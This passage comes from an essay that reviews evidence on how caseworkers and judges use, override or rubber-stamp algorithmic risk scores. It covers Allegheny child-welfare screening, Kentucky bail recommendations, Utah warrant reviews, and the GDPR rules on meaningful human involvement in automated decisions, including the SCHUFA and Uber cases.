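Her death shows that an uncorrected score can have fatal consequences, but neither it nor the 95 per cent figure shows how often officers should have corrected one. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that the interior ministry has not often given academics access to VioGén's data, so outsiders have had little chance to find out. The government announced a major overhaul of the system in January 2025.

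### An accidental test in Allegheny County

The best evidence of what caseworkers do with wrong scores comes from a technical fault. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. The law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations, and hotline staff decide which of the others to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which predicts from county records whether a child will be removed from home or reported again, and gives each report a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool marks the report for "mandatory" investigation, though staff can still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approves.

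Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been reading some of its data wrongly, for instance as zeros, so staff had seen scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what staff had done, using 11,802 reports from before and after the launch. The accidental errors were in effect a test of how staff responded to wrong scores in real cases.

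Staff were good at spotting scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation for almost 60 per cent of the children whose score should have been higher, but for only about 30 per cent of the others. The investigators' findings suggest that staff were right. After visiting, investigators opened a case for more than half of the children whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

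Staff were much worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top band, they treated overrated children much like correctly rated ones. They declined to investigate 43 per cent of the reports that the tool wrongly marked as mandatory, but they also declined to investigate 34 per cent of all reports marked mandatory. A general readiness to disagree with the tool therefore explains most of their apparent success in catching these errors.

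This asymmetry may be reasonable, since an unnecessary visit usually does less harm than leaving a child in danger. It is less encouraging in a benefits office, where the man with the letter needs somebody to notice that a tool has wrongly marked him as suspicious.

The study has limits that De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong, and a "correct" score is just what the tool would have shown with the right data, which may still have been a poor guide to the child's safety. But the study does rule out, at least in this office, the excuse that an official with a score in front of her is unable to question it.

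### Racial gaps in Allegheny

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined whether staff in the same office narrowed or widened the tool's racial gaps. They compared actual decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high risk. After the county sent them better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis*.

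With the new data, following the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff who used the tool investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent, a gap of 7.1 points. The comparison slightly favours the staff, because they investigated fewer children altogether, which could narrow the gap by itself. But if the county had investigated only the reports marked mandatory, it would have reached even fewer children, 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children, and the gap would still have been 11.7 points.

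The result about accuracy did not hold in the new data. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than staff, by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent, but in the second, staff were more accurate, by 50.4 to 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. They also pointed out that staff were not trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool, so those outcomes are a doubtful standard for judging them.

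Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that the tool-only comparison is purely theoretical, because nobody designed the tool to work without people. They compare decisions before and after the launch. Before the launch, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to order an investigation if the report concerned a Black child. The tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points, mostly among the high-risk reports where it recommended an investigation by default. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so they have an interest in its success, but their finding is compatible with the earlier one. Staff and the tool together can produce a smaller gap than either would alone.

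### Whether departing from the tool helps

An official who departs from a score may be correcting it or making a mistake of her own. The strongest evidence that staff can use a score well without obeying it is a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) followed 4,681 children whose families were reported to child protection between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For about half the families, chosen at random, the teams could also see a risk score based mainly on the family's history with the service.

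The teams did not have to use the score, but they consulted it in at least 73 per cent of the cases where they could. Children whose teams could consult it later had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children whose teams could not. The teams with access seem to have chosen better which families to investigate, since they did not investigate more families overall or more of those with high scores. Their notes suggest that a quick summary of the family's past freed them to discuss what had changed, and the score helped most in complicated cases. A broader index of harm to children also improved, though that result was barely statistically significant.

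Other child-protection offices have seen smaller effects. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where computers could display a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Staff investigated fewer low-risk reports in the mornings, but this effect faded over time, and the score made no difference to higher-risk reports. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* reports that caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the tool gave too much weight to the past and did not account for context, but they did not object in principle to using it.

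Caseworkers at the Swedish employment service had similar freedom in many cases and did worse than their tool. The tool recommended that a jobseeker either search alone or join a support programme, and a caseworker decided after a remote meeting. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, analysed 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers in 2022. Because the booking system assigned jobseekers to caseworkers more or less at random, she could estimate what would have happened if every caseworker had followed the tool.

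Among people whom caseworkers left to search alone, the share who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the tool's recommendations. This suggests caseworkers were worse than the tool at identifying people who could manage without help. Only one caseworker in five did better than the tool on this measure, and overall employment also fell. Yet the tool was only modestly accurate. It classified 68 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 per cent for random guessing.

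Rambjer doubts that the caseworkers were simply bad at predicting. When they gave a jobseeker's good prospects as their reason for overriding the tool, they chose better than chance. They may have had other aims, such as respecting what jobseekers wanted, which the rules required them to consider. Even so, a manager who saw them agreeing with the tool and urged them to override it more often would probably have made things worse for jobseekers.

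### Experiments with good and bad advice

Experimenters can control what advice people get, though usually only in invented cases. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, describes three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from human experts.

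The first experiment, with 605 people, found no sign that participants deferred more to the algorithm than to the experts. The second, with 904, confirmed this but also found what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or from experts. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They did not defer more to the algorithm either, and selective adherence did not appear.

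Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were on their guard because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm when investigating parents for childcare benefit fraud. That is plausible, but the experiment could not test it, and civil servants may differ from the general public for other reasons. The results on automation bias show only that participants trusted a machine no more than an expert. An official who defers to any confident adviser, despite the evidence in the file, would show no automation bias by this measure and would still refuse the man with the letter.

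In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers correct discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair system, though their own prejudices still had some effect. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

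The study's participants were not public officials, and a real loan officer has more to lose than they did. But the result fits with selective adherence. A person who shares a tool's bias will have trouble noticing it, because the biased recommendation looks right to her. Allegheny's staff narrowed a racial gap, but human reviewers elsewhere won't necessarily do the same.

### From a score to a written draft

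The tools in these field studies gave staff a number or a category, and staff had to supply the reasons themselves. None of the studies involved a language model, which can summarise the file and draft the refusal letter, with reasons that sound as if somebody had weighed the evidence.

Allegheny's tool did not explain its scores or show the data behind them. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if it had, staff might have noticed the fault sooner, but they might also have trusted the tool's version of the data, stopped looking at the original records, and so missed more errors. This second risk is greater with a draft letter, because an official can read it carefully and never learn what it leaves out.

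On the other hand, a draft that quotes the brother's letter and says where to find it could save her the time she now spends searching. The studies of risk scores cannot show which of these happens more often. A department could find out by planting errors in drafts and comparing how often caseworkers catch them with and without a requirement to open the file first.

### Why some offices catch errors

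The offices with the most detailed evidence differed in several ways at once.

| Office | What staff could learn beyond the tool's data | Cost of departing from the tool | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Whatever came up in a short interview | A written reason, which the system recorded | Few open changes, some steering of answers |
| Allegheny hotline | The caller's account and the original records | A supervisor's approval for the highest scores | Staff caught many scores that were too low, fewer that were too high |
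| Colorado teams | The new allegation | None | Fewer hospital admissions for injuries |
| Swedish employment service | What the jobseeker said in a remote meeting | A reason or a committee's approval in some cases | Slightly worse employment results |

Access to other information looks like the most important difference. Allegheny's staff had heard the call and could look up the records that the tool had misread, and the Colorado teams knew about an allegation that the score left out. The Swedish caseworkers also learned things in their meetings that were not in the tool's data, but they did worse, probably because people are better at noticing a fact that contradicts a score than at forecasting someone's future. If so, the caseworker with the ninety files has the easier kind of task, because she only has to read that the other claim belongs to the brother of the man with the letter. This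 is an inference from comparing offices, since no study here varied only what staff could see.

Time pressure is an obvious possible explanation in Poland, where counsellors had about twenty seconds for each question. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite laboratory research which found that time pressure may increase reliance on automation. But the Colorado teams also had only minutes for each report. They had several people in the room, and one could look up records while another took notes, so minutes per case may be a poor measure of how much attention a case gets. None of the field studies tested the effect of giving staff more time.

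The effect of making overrides harder is difficult to separate from the effect of the score itself. In Allegheny, the share of the highest-scoring reports that were investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent when the tool was introduced, but the rule requiring a supervisor's approval for overrides began at the same time, and either could have caused the rise. Staff still overrode about a third of the mandatory recommendations they saw, so having to ask a supervisor does not necessarily stop people from disagreeing, and whether it does presumably depends on how readily the supervisor approves.

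Allegheny's hotline staff got very little feedback, so feedback cannot explain why they caught errors. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that the staff did not learn what happened to the families, whether or not they had ordered an investigation. The Swedish caseworkers handed jobseekers over to others and had no lasting caseload. Regular news of outcomes might have helped both groups predict better, but nobody has tested this in either office.

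The evidence on training is also indirect. Before the Colorado trial, staff practised on examples chosen to stop them from deciding on the score alone, but the same trained staff handled both groups of families, so the trial cannot show whether the practice helped. Experience of working without a tool may matter more. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline staff, found that newer workers followed the risk scores more closely than senior colleagues who had made such decisions before the tool existed. Following good scores closely is not a fault, and the two groups may differ in other ways. But Allegheny's staff had their success in the tool's first seventeen months, when they had already learned to read the records without a score. Officials who start work after a tool arrives may never learn to do that unless they have to decide some cases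 before seeing the recommendation.

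## What judges do with risk scores

American judges can disagree with a tool more easily than most caseworkers can. A judge deciding whether someone should wait for trial in jail does not need a supervisor's consent to depart from a risk score, and the decision legally belongs to the judge. If officials followed tools mainly because of their low rank and strict consent rules, judges should depart from scores fairly freely. Judges do depart from them freely, but it is much less clear that this helps.

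### From a checklist to a bail decision

After an arrest, a judge decides the terms on which the defendant can go home before trial. The judge can release him on a promise to return or set money bail, which he must pay to get out. If he can't pay, he stays in jail without having been convicted. In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested Keith White on drug, traffic and gun charges. As McKay (2025) recounts in *Who decides?*, the judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A defendant can lose his job after even a few days in jail, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty.

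Bail is supposed to be the lowest amount that will bring the defendant back to court and keep the public safe. A pretrial risk score estimates the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes the checklist that Kentucky used from March 2011 to June 2013. An officer of the court's pretrial service answered twelve yes-or-no questions about the defendant, each worth a fixed number of points. Having another case pending added seven points. Having no verified local address, earlier misdemeanour convictions, or a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two points each. A defendant with all four would score 13, which counted as moderate risk. If he had also once missed a court date for a traffic violation, he would score 14, the lowest high-risk score.

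Within 24 hours of the defendant's arrival in jail, the officer telephoned a judge and described the defendant, the charges and the incident. The defendant was not on the call. The officer gave the judge the risk level, "moderate" or "high", but not the number of points, and the judge decided in a few minutes.

Before trial, a judge must decide how likely a defendant is to commit misconduct and how high that likelihood must be to justify jailing someone who hasn't been convicted. A risk score helps only with the first question. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores at sentencing, where they usually estimate how likely a convicted person is to offend again. The judge must also decide what punishment the crime deserves, which no prediction can settle.

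### Kentucky's default

Until June 2011, Kentucky's judges could hear a defendant's risk level but got no recommendation. The legislature, concerned about the growing number of people in jail, then made release the default for most defendants. Under *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes, a court "shall order" a low-risk defendant released without posting money. The same applies to a moderate-risk defendant, but the court must consider adding conditions such as GPS monitoring. The legislature set no default for high-risk defendants. In January 2025, the statutes still contained the default, along with an explicit requirement that courts consider the risk assessment.

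The law was less strict in practice than the word "shall" suggests. The court itself determines whether a defendant poses a low risk, so a judge who doubts the score can reach a different conclusion. The duty to give reasons was also narrow. The section requires a written order when a court denies release under a scheme that credits defendants with $100 towards their bail for each day in jail. A companion section on certain drug charges imposes a similar duty. For an ordinary override, according to Albright, a judge only had to say a few words to the officer on the telephone, such as "flight risk".

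The legislature was asking judges for a large change. It recommended release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores, meaning those below 14. About 90 per cent of defendants scored in that range, but judges had been releasing only 32 per cent without money bail. To match that rate, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4. It could have used either cut-off with the same checklist.

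Megan Stevenson, a law professor, tracked the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Releases changed less than bail terms, presumably because some defendants who no longer had to post money would have posted it anyway. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) estimate that releases would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default, but they rose by 4, with wide variation between judges.

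A before-and-after comparison can pick up the effects of other changes, and this reform contained several. The bill also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so the mix of defendants who came before a judge may have changed. But judges clearly often overrode the default. Even in the first two years, by Albright's figures, they required money from about half of the defendants for whom the legislature had recommended release without it.

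### Who got the exceptions

In an earlier study from 2019, Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites Kentucky as a place where a tool meant to reform bail increased racial disparities in release. But Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for differences in regional trends.

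The findings may be compatible. Part of the widening gap in Albright's 2019 study arose because judges in counties with more white residents changed their habits more than judges elsewhere. A judge who ignored the reform for everybody treated no one worse because of race, even though Black defendants as a group gained less from it. A judge who followed the default for white defendants but not for Black defendants with the same score is much more blameworthy.

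When a judge overrides a risk score by telephone and gives "flight risk" as the reason, that reason can sound acceptable even if the judge's pattern of overrides is not. A court could detect the pattern only by comparing many of the judge's overrides for defendants with similar scores and charges. This is a weakness of letting officials depart from a tool for any stated reason.

### Recommendations as cover

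Albright (2025) examines why a recommendation would change judges' decisions when they already know the risk level. The study covers about 131,000 first bail decisions made while Kentucky's checklist stayed the same. If a recommendation affects judges only by informing them about risk, adding one should have made no difference.

The reform made a large difference. Compared with high-risk defendants, those with low and moderate scores became about 15 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, up from 31 per cent. Albright also compared defendants on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points, which separates moderate from high risk. Before the reform, those just below the line were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". After it, they were 12.7 percentage points more likely.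 The difference of 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40 per cent, since only 16 per cent of defendants with a score of 14 were released without money bail.

That estimate is a little too high, because some judges may not have asked for the risk level until the reform required it. Albright estimated how common this was by comparing leniency on either side of the line between low and moderate risk, where the recommendation is the same. The gap was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges were already using the level in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Correcting for the remaining cases leaves an effect of 30 to 40 per cent. Judges also became more lenient towards people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, although they could hardly have learned anything about these defendants from the recommendation.

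Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a mistake cheaper for the judge. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If a judge jails someone who would have behaved perfectly well, nobody ever finds out. In a model that assumes judges care only about their reputations, a judge sets money bail if

*p* × *M* > *q* × *D*

Here *p* is the chance that the defendant will misbehave if released without money bail, and *M* is the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens. The chance that money bail will keep him in jail is *q*, and *D* is the damage to the judge's reputation from having jailed him. Suppose *p* is 20 per cent, *q* is 50 per cent, *M* is 40 and *D* is 10. Then *pM* is 8 and *qD* is 5, so the judge sets money bail. Now suppose the legislature recommends release. If something goes wrong, the judge can say that lawmakers wanted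 the defendant released, so *M* falls to 20. That lowers *pM* to 4, and the judge releases him even though his risk has not changed.

Some anecdotes support this account. Albright cites New York judges who routinely said in court that the law had forced them to release people. In Milwaukee, a man given low bail went on to commit a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants changed little.

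However, Kentucky's figures also fit a more respectable motive than avoiding blame. The recommendation came from elected lawmakers, in a statute that says "shall", and a judge may have complied because lawmakers are entitled to set bail policy, a reason Weber would have approved of. Albright had no record of the telephone calls, and either motive would have produced much the same figures. The election study favours blame avoidance as the explanation, since a recommendation does not gain authority as polling day approaches, but that study concerns recommendations to detain.

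If judges followed recommendations to release defendants because the judges wanted to protect themselves from blame, their reason had nothing to do with the defendants. They would not have fully endorsed those decisions, because they could not have given that reason to the defendant or to a later victim. The decisions may still have been better than the ones they replaced, because the recommendations counteracted judges' tendency to jail people for fear of making a visible mistake.

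A harsh recommendation protects an official from blame just as well as a lenient one. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022), Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess treat a recommendation as a default that carries a penalty for departing from it, as when a judge is reluctant to overrule a high-risk score. The caseworker with the ninety files is in that position. She can blame the tool if she approves a flagged refusal that proves wrong, but she has nobody else to blame if she pays the man with the letter and he turns out to be a fraudster.

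### Young offenders in Virginia

Virginia has given judges risk scores at sentencing since the early 2000s, mainly to identify people convicted of non-violent felonies who could safely avoid prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment.

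They attribute this partly to judges' systematic departures from the recommendations. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a risk score. Judges have long been more lenient with young offenders because they think them less to blame, and they stayed lenient after the scores were introduced. If the goal is to prevent crime, these departures look like errors. But a judge who believes that a nineteen-year-old deserves a lighter sentence than a forty-year-old has not mispredicted anything, and could defend the sentence in open court.

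Some departures in Virginia had weaker explanations. *Judging Risk*, by Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, reports that judges there varied widely in how much they used the scores and, in a survey, disagreed about whether to use risk assessment at all. A defendant's sentence could therefore depend on which judge he got. A modest gain may also have gone undetected, since it would be hard to distinguish from other changes in crime and sentencing.

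### Overrides in bail court

Bail judges can less easily use this defence where the law allows them to consider only factors relevant to the risk of misconduct. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* studies judges under this restriction and measures whether they improve on an algorithm when they override it.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers can partly overcome this problem by comparing judges who see similar defendants. Suppose one judge releases 90 defendants in 100, of whom 18 misbehave, and another releases 80 in 100, of whom 13 misbehave. If the stricter judge's 80 are similar to 80 of the lenient judge's 90, the ten extra releases account for the five extra cases of misconduct, so about half of the people whom only the stricter judge would detain would have behaved well. This assumes that the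 two judges rank defendants in much the same way, which they may not do.

Using quasi-experimental methods, Angelova and colleagues found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues offer suggestive evidence that these judges were more likely than the others to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, and that they overreacted less to highly salient events. That fits what happened at the Allegheny hotline, where staff could catch wrong scores because they had heard the call and could look at the original records. The judges' performance also counts against abolishing overrides altogether, since that would prevent the best judges' corrections as well as the other judges' mistakes.

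### The Dane County trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested whether scores from the Public Safety Assessment, a checklist of nine factors, help judges. In each case, chance determined whether the judge received the score and its recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) uses the results to compare judges alone, judges with the score, and an algorithm alone.

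Randomisation avoids much of the problem of hidden outcomes. Suppose judges see the score for one group of 1,000 defendants but not for another group of 1,000. With the score, they release 700 without cash bail, and 600 of those behave well. Without it, they release 680 without cash bail, and 570 behave well. Because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. So judges with the score must have imposed cash bail needlessly on about 30 fewer people, even though nobody can identify them.

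In the real trial, however, the recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate. Replacing the judge with either the risk score or a large language model made decisions less accurate. The trial covered one kind of decision in one county, so a different tool or court might give another result. Language models have also improved quickly, so the finding about them may not last.

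This and the finding that an algorithm beats nine judges in ten can both be true, because the studies examined different courts and a tool can rank defendants well even if its designers put the cut-off in the wrong place. Kentucky's legislature could have chosen a cut-off of 4 or 14 without changing anyone's rank.

### What the measures leave out

Judges often override risk scores, and they often make things worse when they do. Part of the reason is that they can be responding to a frightening news story or a defendant's manner rather than to the reasons in the case. A judge whose overrides are no better than chance is controlling the outcome without exercising much judgment about it.

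But the studies also leave out some of what judges are supposed to care about. Most count missed court dates and new arrests. A man who missed court because his bus broke down may count the same as one who fled the state, and a new arrest depends on where the police patrol as well as on what the defendant does. The 83 days that Keith White spent in jail affect a misconduct rate only because he could not commit misconduct during them. A judge who gives weight to a defendant's job and children may have good reasons to accept a slightly higher misconduct rate.

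Hidden outcomes distort the tools as well. Kentucky built its checklist from records of past cases, which could not include how defendants who were never released would have behaved if they had been. If judges had been jailing some kinds of defendant unnecessarily, the data would have contained few examples of those defendants doing well on release.

Overriding a low risk score to detain someone also prevents a judge from learning whether the detention was necessary. Judges hear about releases that go badly, sometimes from a newspaper, but never about unnecessary detentions, so over the years a strict judge sees plenty of evidence that leniency is dangerous and none that strictness is wasteful. Such a judge can sincerely believe the overrides are wise, and it would be harsh to blame anyone for missing something that no single case could reveal. Court administrators are better placed to notice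 it because they can compare judges across thousands of cases. A judge who has seen such a comparison and carries on as before has a much weaker excuse.

### Utah's search warrants

Officials can approve requests hastily even when no algorithm has made a recommendation. To search a home or phone, an American police officer normally has to persuade a judge that there is probable cause, which is roughly a good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The officer writes the application, and nobody speaks for the person whose property the police want to search. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), by Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley, examines how judges in Utah handle these applications. Officers there submit them through a statewide electronic platform that does not propose an outcome.

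The study covers more than 33,000 warrant applications over three years, and according to Jotwell it is the largest of its kind in the United States. Judges approved over 93 per cent of applications on first submission and eventually approved 98 per cent. The median review took three minutes. Judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within sixty seconds. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) gives the number of these warrants as more than 3,000.

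The approval rate alone would prove little, because officers may apply only when they have a strong case. The review times are stronger evidence, since somebody who reads 250 words a minute needs three minutes just to read 750 words. After taking the length and complexity of the applications into account, de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges approved many without reading them carefully or in full. Members of Utah's judiciary dispute the study's conclusions (KSL NewsRadio, 2026). An experienced judge can deal quickly with a short application in a familiar form, and a quick approval may be correct.

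Judges approve nearly all the warrant applications police send them but reject many recommendations from risk scores, possibly because both habits protect the judge. In Kentucky, judges who overrode the default usually did so by requiring money bail, which avoided the risk of a visible mistake. In Utah, a judge who refuses a warrant may hear about the evidence that was lost, while one who approves a pointless search is less likely to hear from the people whose home was searched. No study has tested this explanation across the two settings. Utah's courts could at least test whether judges approve warrants too hastily by planting applications that lack probable cause and counting how many the judges sign.

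## Legal tests of meaningful human involvement

Data protection law in Britain and the European Union distinguishes people who take a real part in a decision from those who only sign it. Its strongest protections apply when no human takes a real part. An organisation that uses software to refuse people therefore has a reason to put a human at the end of the process, but much less reason to make sure that person does more than sign.

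### Article 22 and the price of a signature

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still let a computer decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human step in. The person can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved.

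Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose two benefits offices use the same fraud tool. The first lets the tool refuse claims by itself, so it needs a law that authorises this and protects claimants. The second employs a caseworker to click "approve" ninety times a day. If her clicks count as human decisions, Article 22 does not apply to the second office, even though its claimants get the same refusals. The office still has to follow the GDPR's general rules, for example on accuracy.

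Joint guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, warn that an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Human oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If she routinely applies computer-generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated.

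### A credit score as a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, concerns an automated system and a human decision-maker at different companies. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

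The German court that referred the case saw a gap in legal protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it had not made a decision, and the lender could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The Court of Justice closed the gap by treating the score itself as an automated decision if the agency's clients give it "a determining role" in granting credit, in the words of the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). The test in the judgment itself, quoted in the National Law Review, is whether the client "draws strongly" on the score. The Court of Justice left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

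The ruling matters for officials because it places the legal decision earlier in the process. If caseworkers approve whatever the fraud tool flags, a claimant can argue that the flag was the decision and that their approval added nothing. The argument may fail, because SCHUFA and the lender were separate companies. A department that runs its own tool can explain both the flag and the refusal, so the gap that worried the German court is narrower.

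It is also unclear how to prove that an official draws strongly on a flag, because a high rate of agreement with the tool does not show whether she read the files.

### Uber's two reviewers

A Dutch case shows how courts may treat human reviewers who leave no record of their review. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Software had flagged the drivers, and internal protocols then required two members of a risk team to confirm the fraud. According to the law firm De Clercq, the court of first instance accepted Uber's account that two members of a specialised team had to agree, and held that this was meaningful human intervention. As described, the procedure is better than having one caseworker spend five minutes on each file.

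In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions, and that the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* places the team in Kraków and says that examples and figures were lacking for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before making a block permanent. The court found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers had advised the drivers' lawyer. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made human intervention plausible enough.

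The appeal depended on who had the burden of proof. Courts usually presume that officials have done their duty, but the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it handles data lawfully, and Uber lost because it could not show what its reviewers had done. This requirement greatly helps someone like the man with the letter, who cannot find out whether the caseworker opened his file. It also creates a risk of ruling against an organisation that reviewed its cases properly, since Uber's staff may have studied every case but kept poor records.

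An interview is weaker proof of meaningful human involvement than the court's treatment of the fourth driver suggests, because a reviewer can listen politely with her mind made up. But the driver at least gets a chance to mention facts missing from the software's data, and if the driver does, the reviewer can no longer say that nobody told her about them.

### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest GDPR fine so far. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a notice from the EDPB, which coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, had permanently removed some whose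 ratings stayed low, and had told drivers too little about this.

Uber has appealed. According to Sterling's Reuters story, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that its suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because low ratings led to the removal of only 126 drivers in Europe in 2021.

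The fine and the Amsterdam ruling rest on different findings, although press coverage can make the fine look like a sequel. The CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) gives the ground for the fine as a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine therefore punishes a company for having no reviewer rather than an ineffective one. It gives other companies a financial reason to hire reviewers, and the 2023 ruling gives them some reason to keep evidence that those reviewers actually review decisions.

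### Britain's new test

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. The old law banned solely automated decisions with significant effects, subject to narrow exceptions, while the new law generally allows them if the organisation provides safeguards. The organisation must tell people about such decisions and let them make their case, have a human intervene and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses especially sensitive information, such as health data, which a disability benefit claim usually contains.

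This weakens the incentive to employ nominal signers, because an organisation that wants to automate can now often do so openly. But safeguards cost money, and an organisation still has no duty to provide them if there is a human in the process.

The Act also supplies a definition. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Draft guidance of 31 March 2026 from the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spells this out. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should meet five criteria:

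1. She assesses and reviews the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome.
2. She is able to influence the outcome.
3. She has the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
4. She has the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
5. She takes into account the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based.

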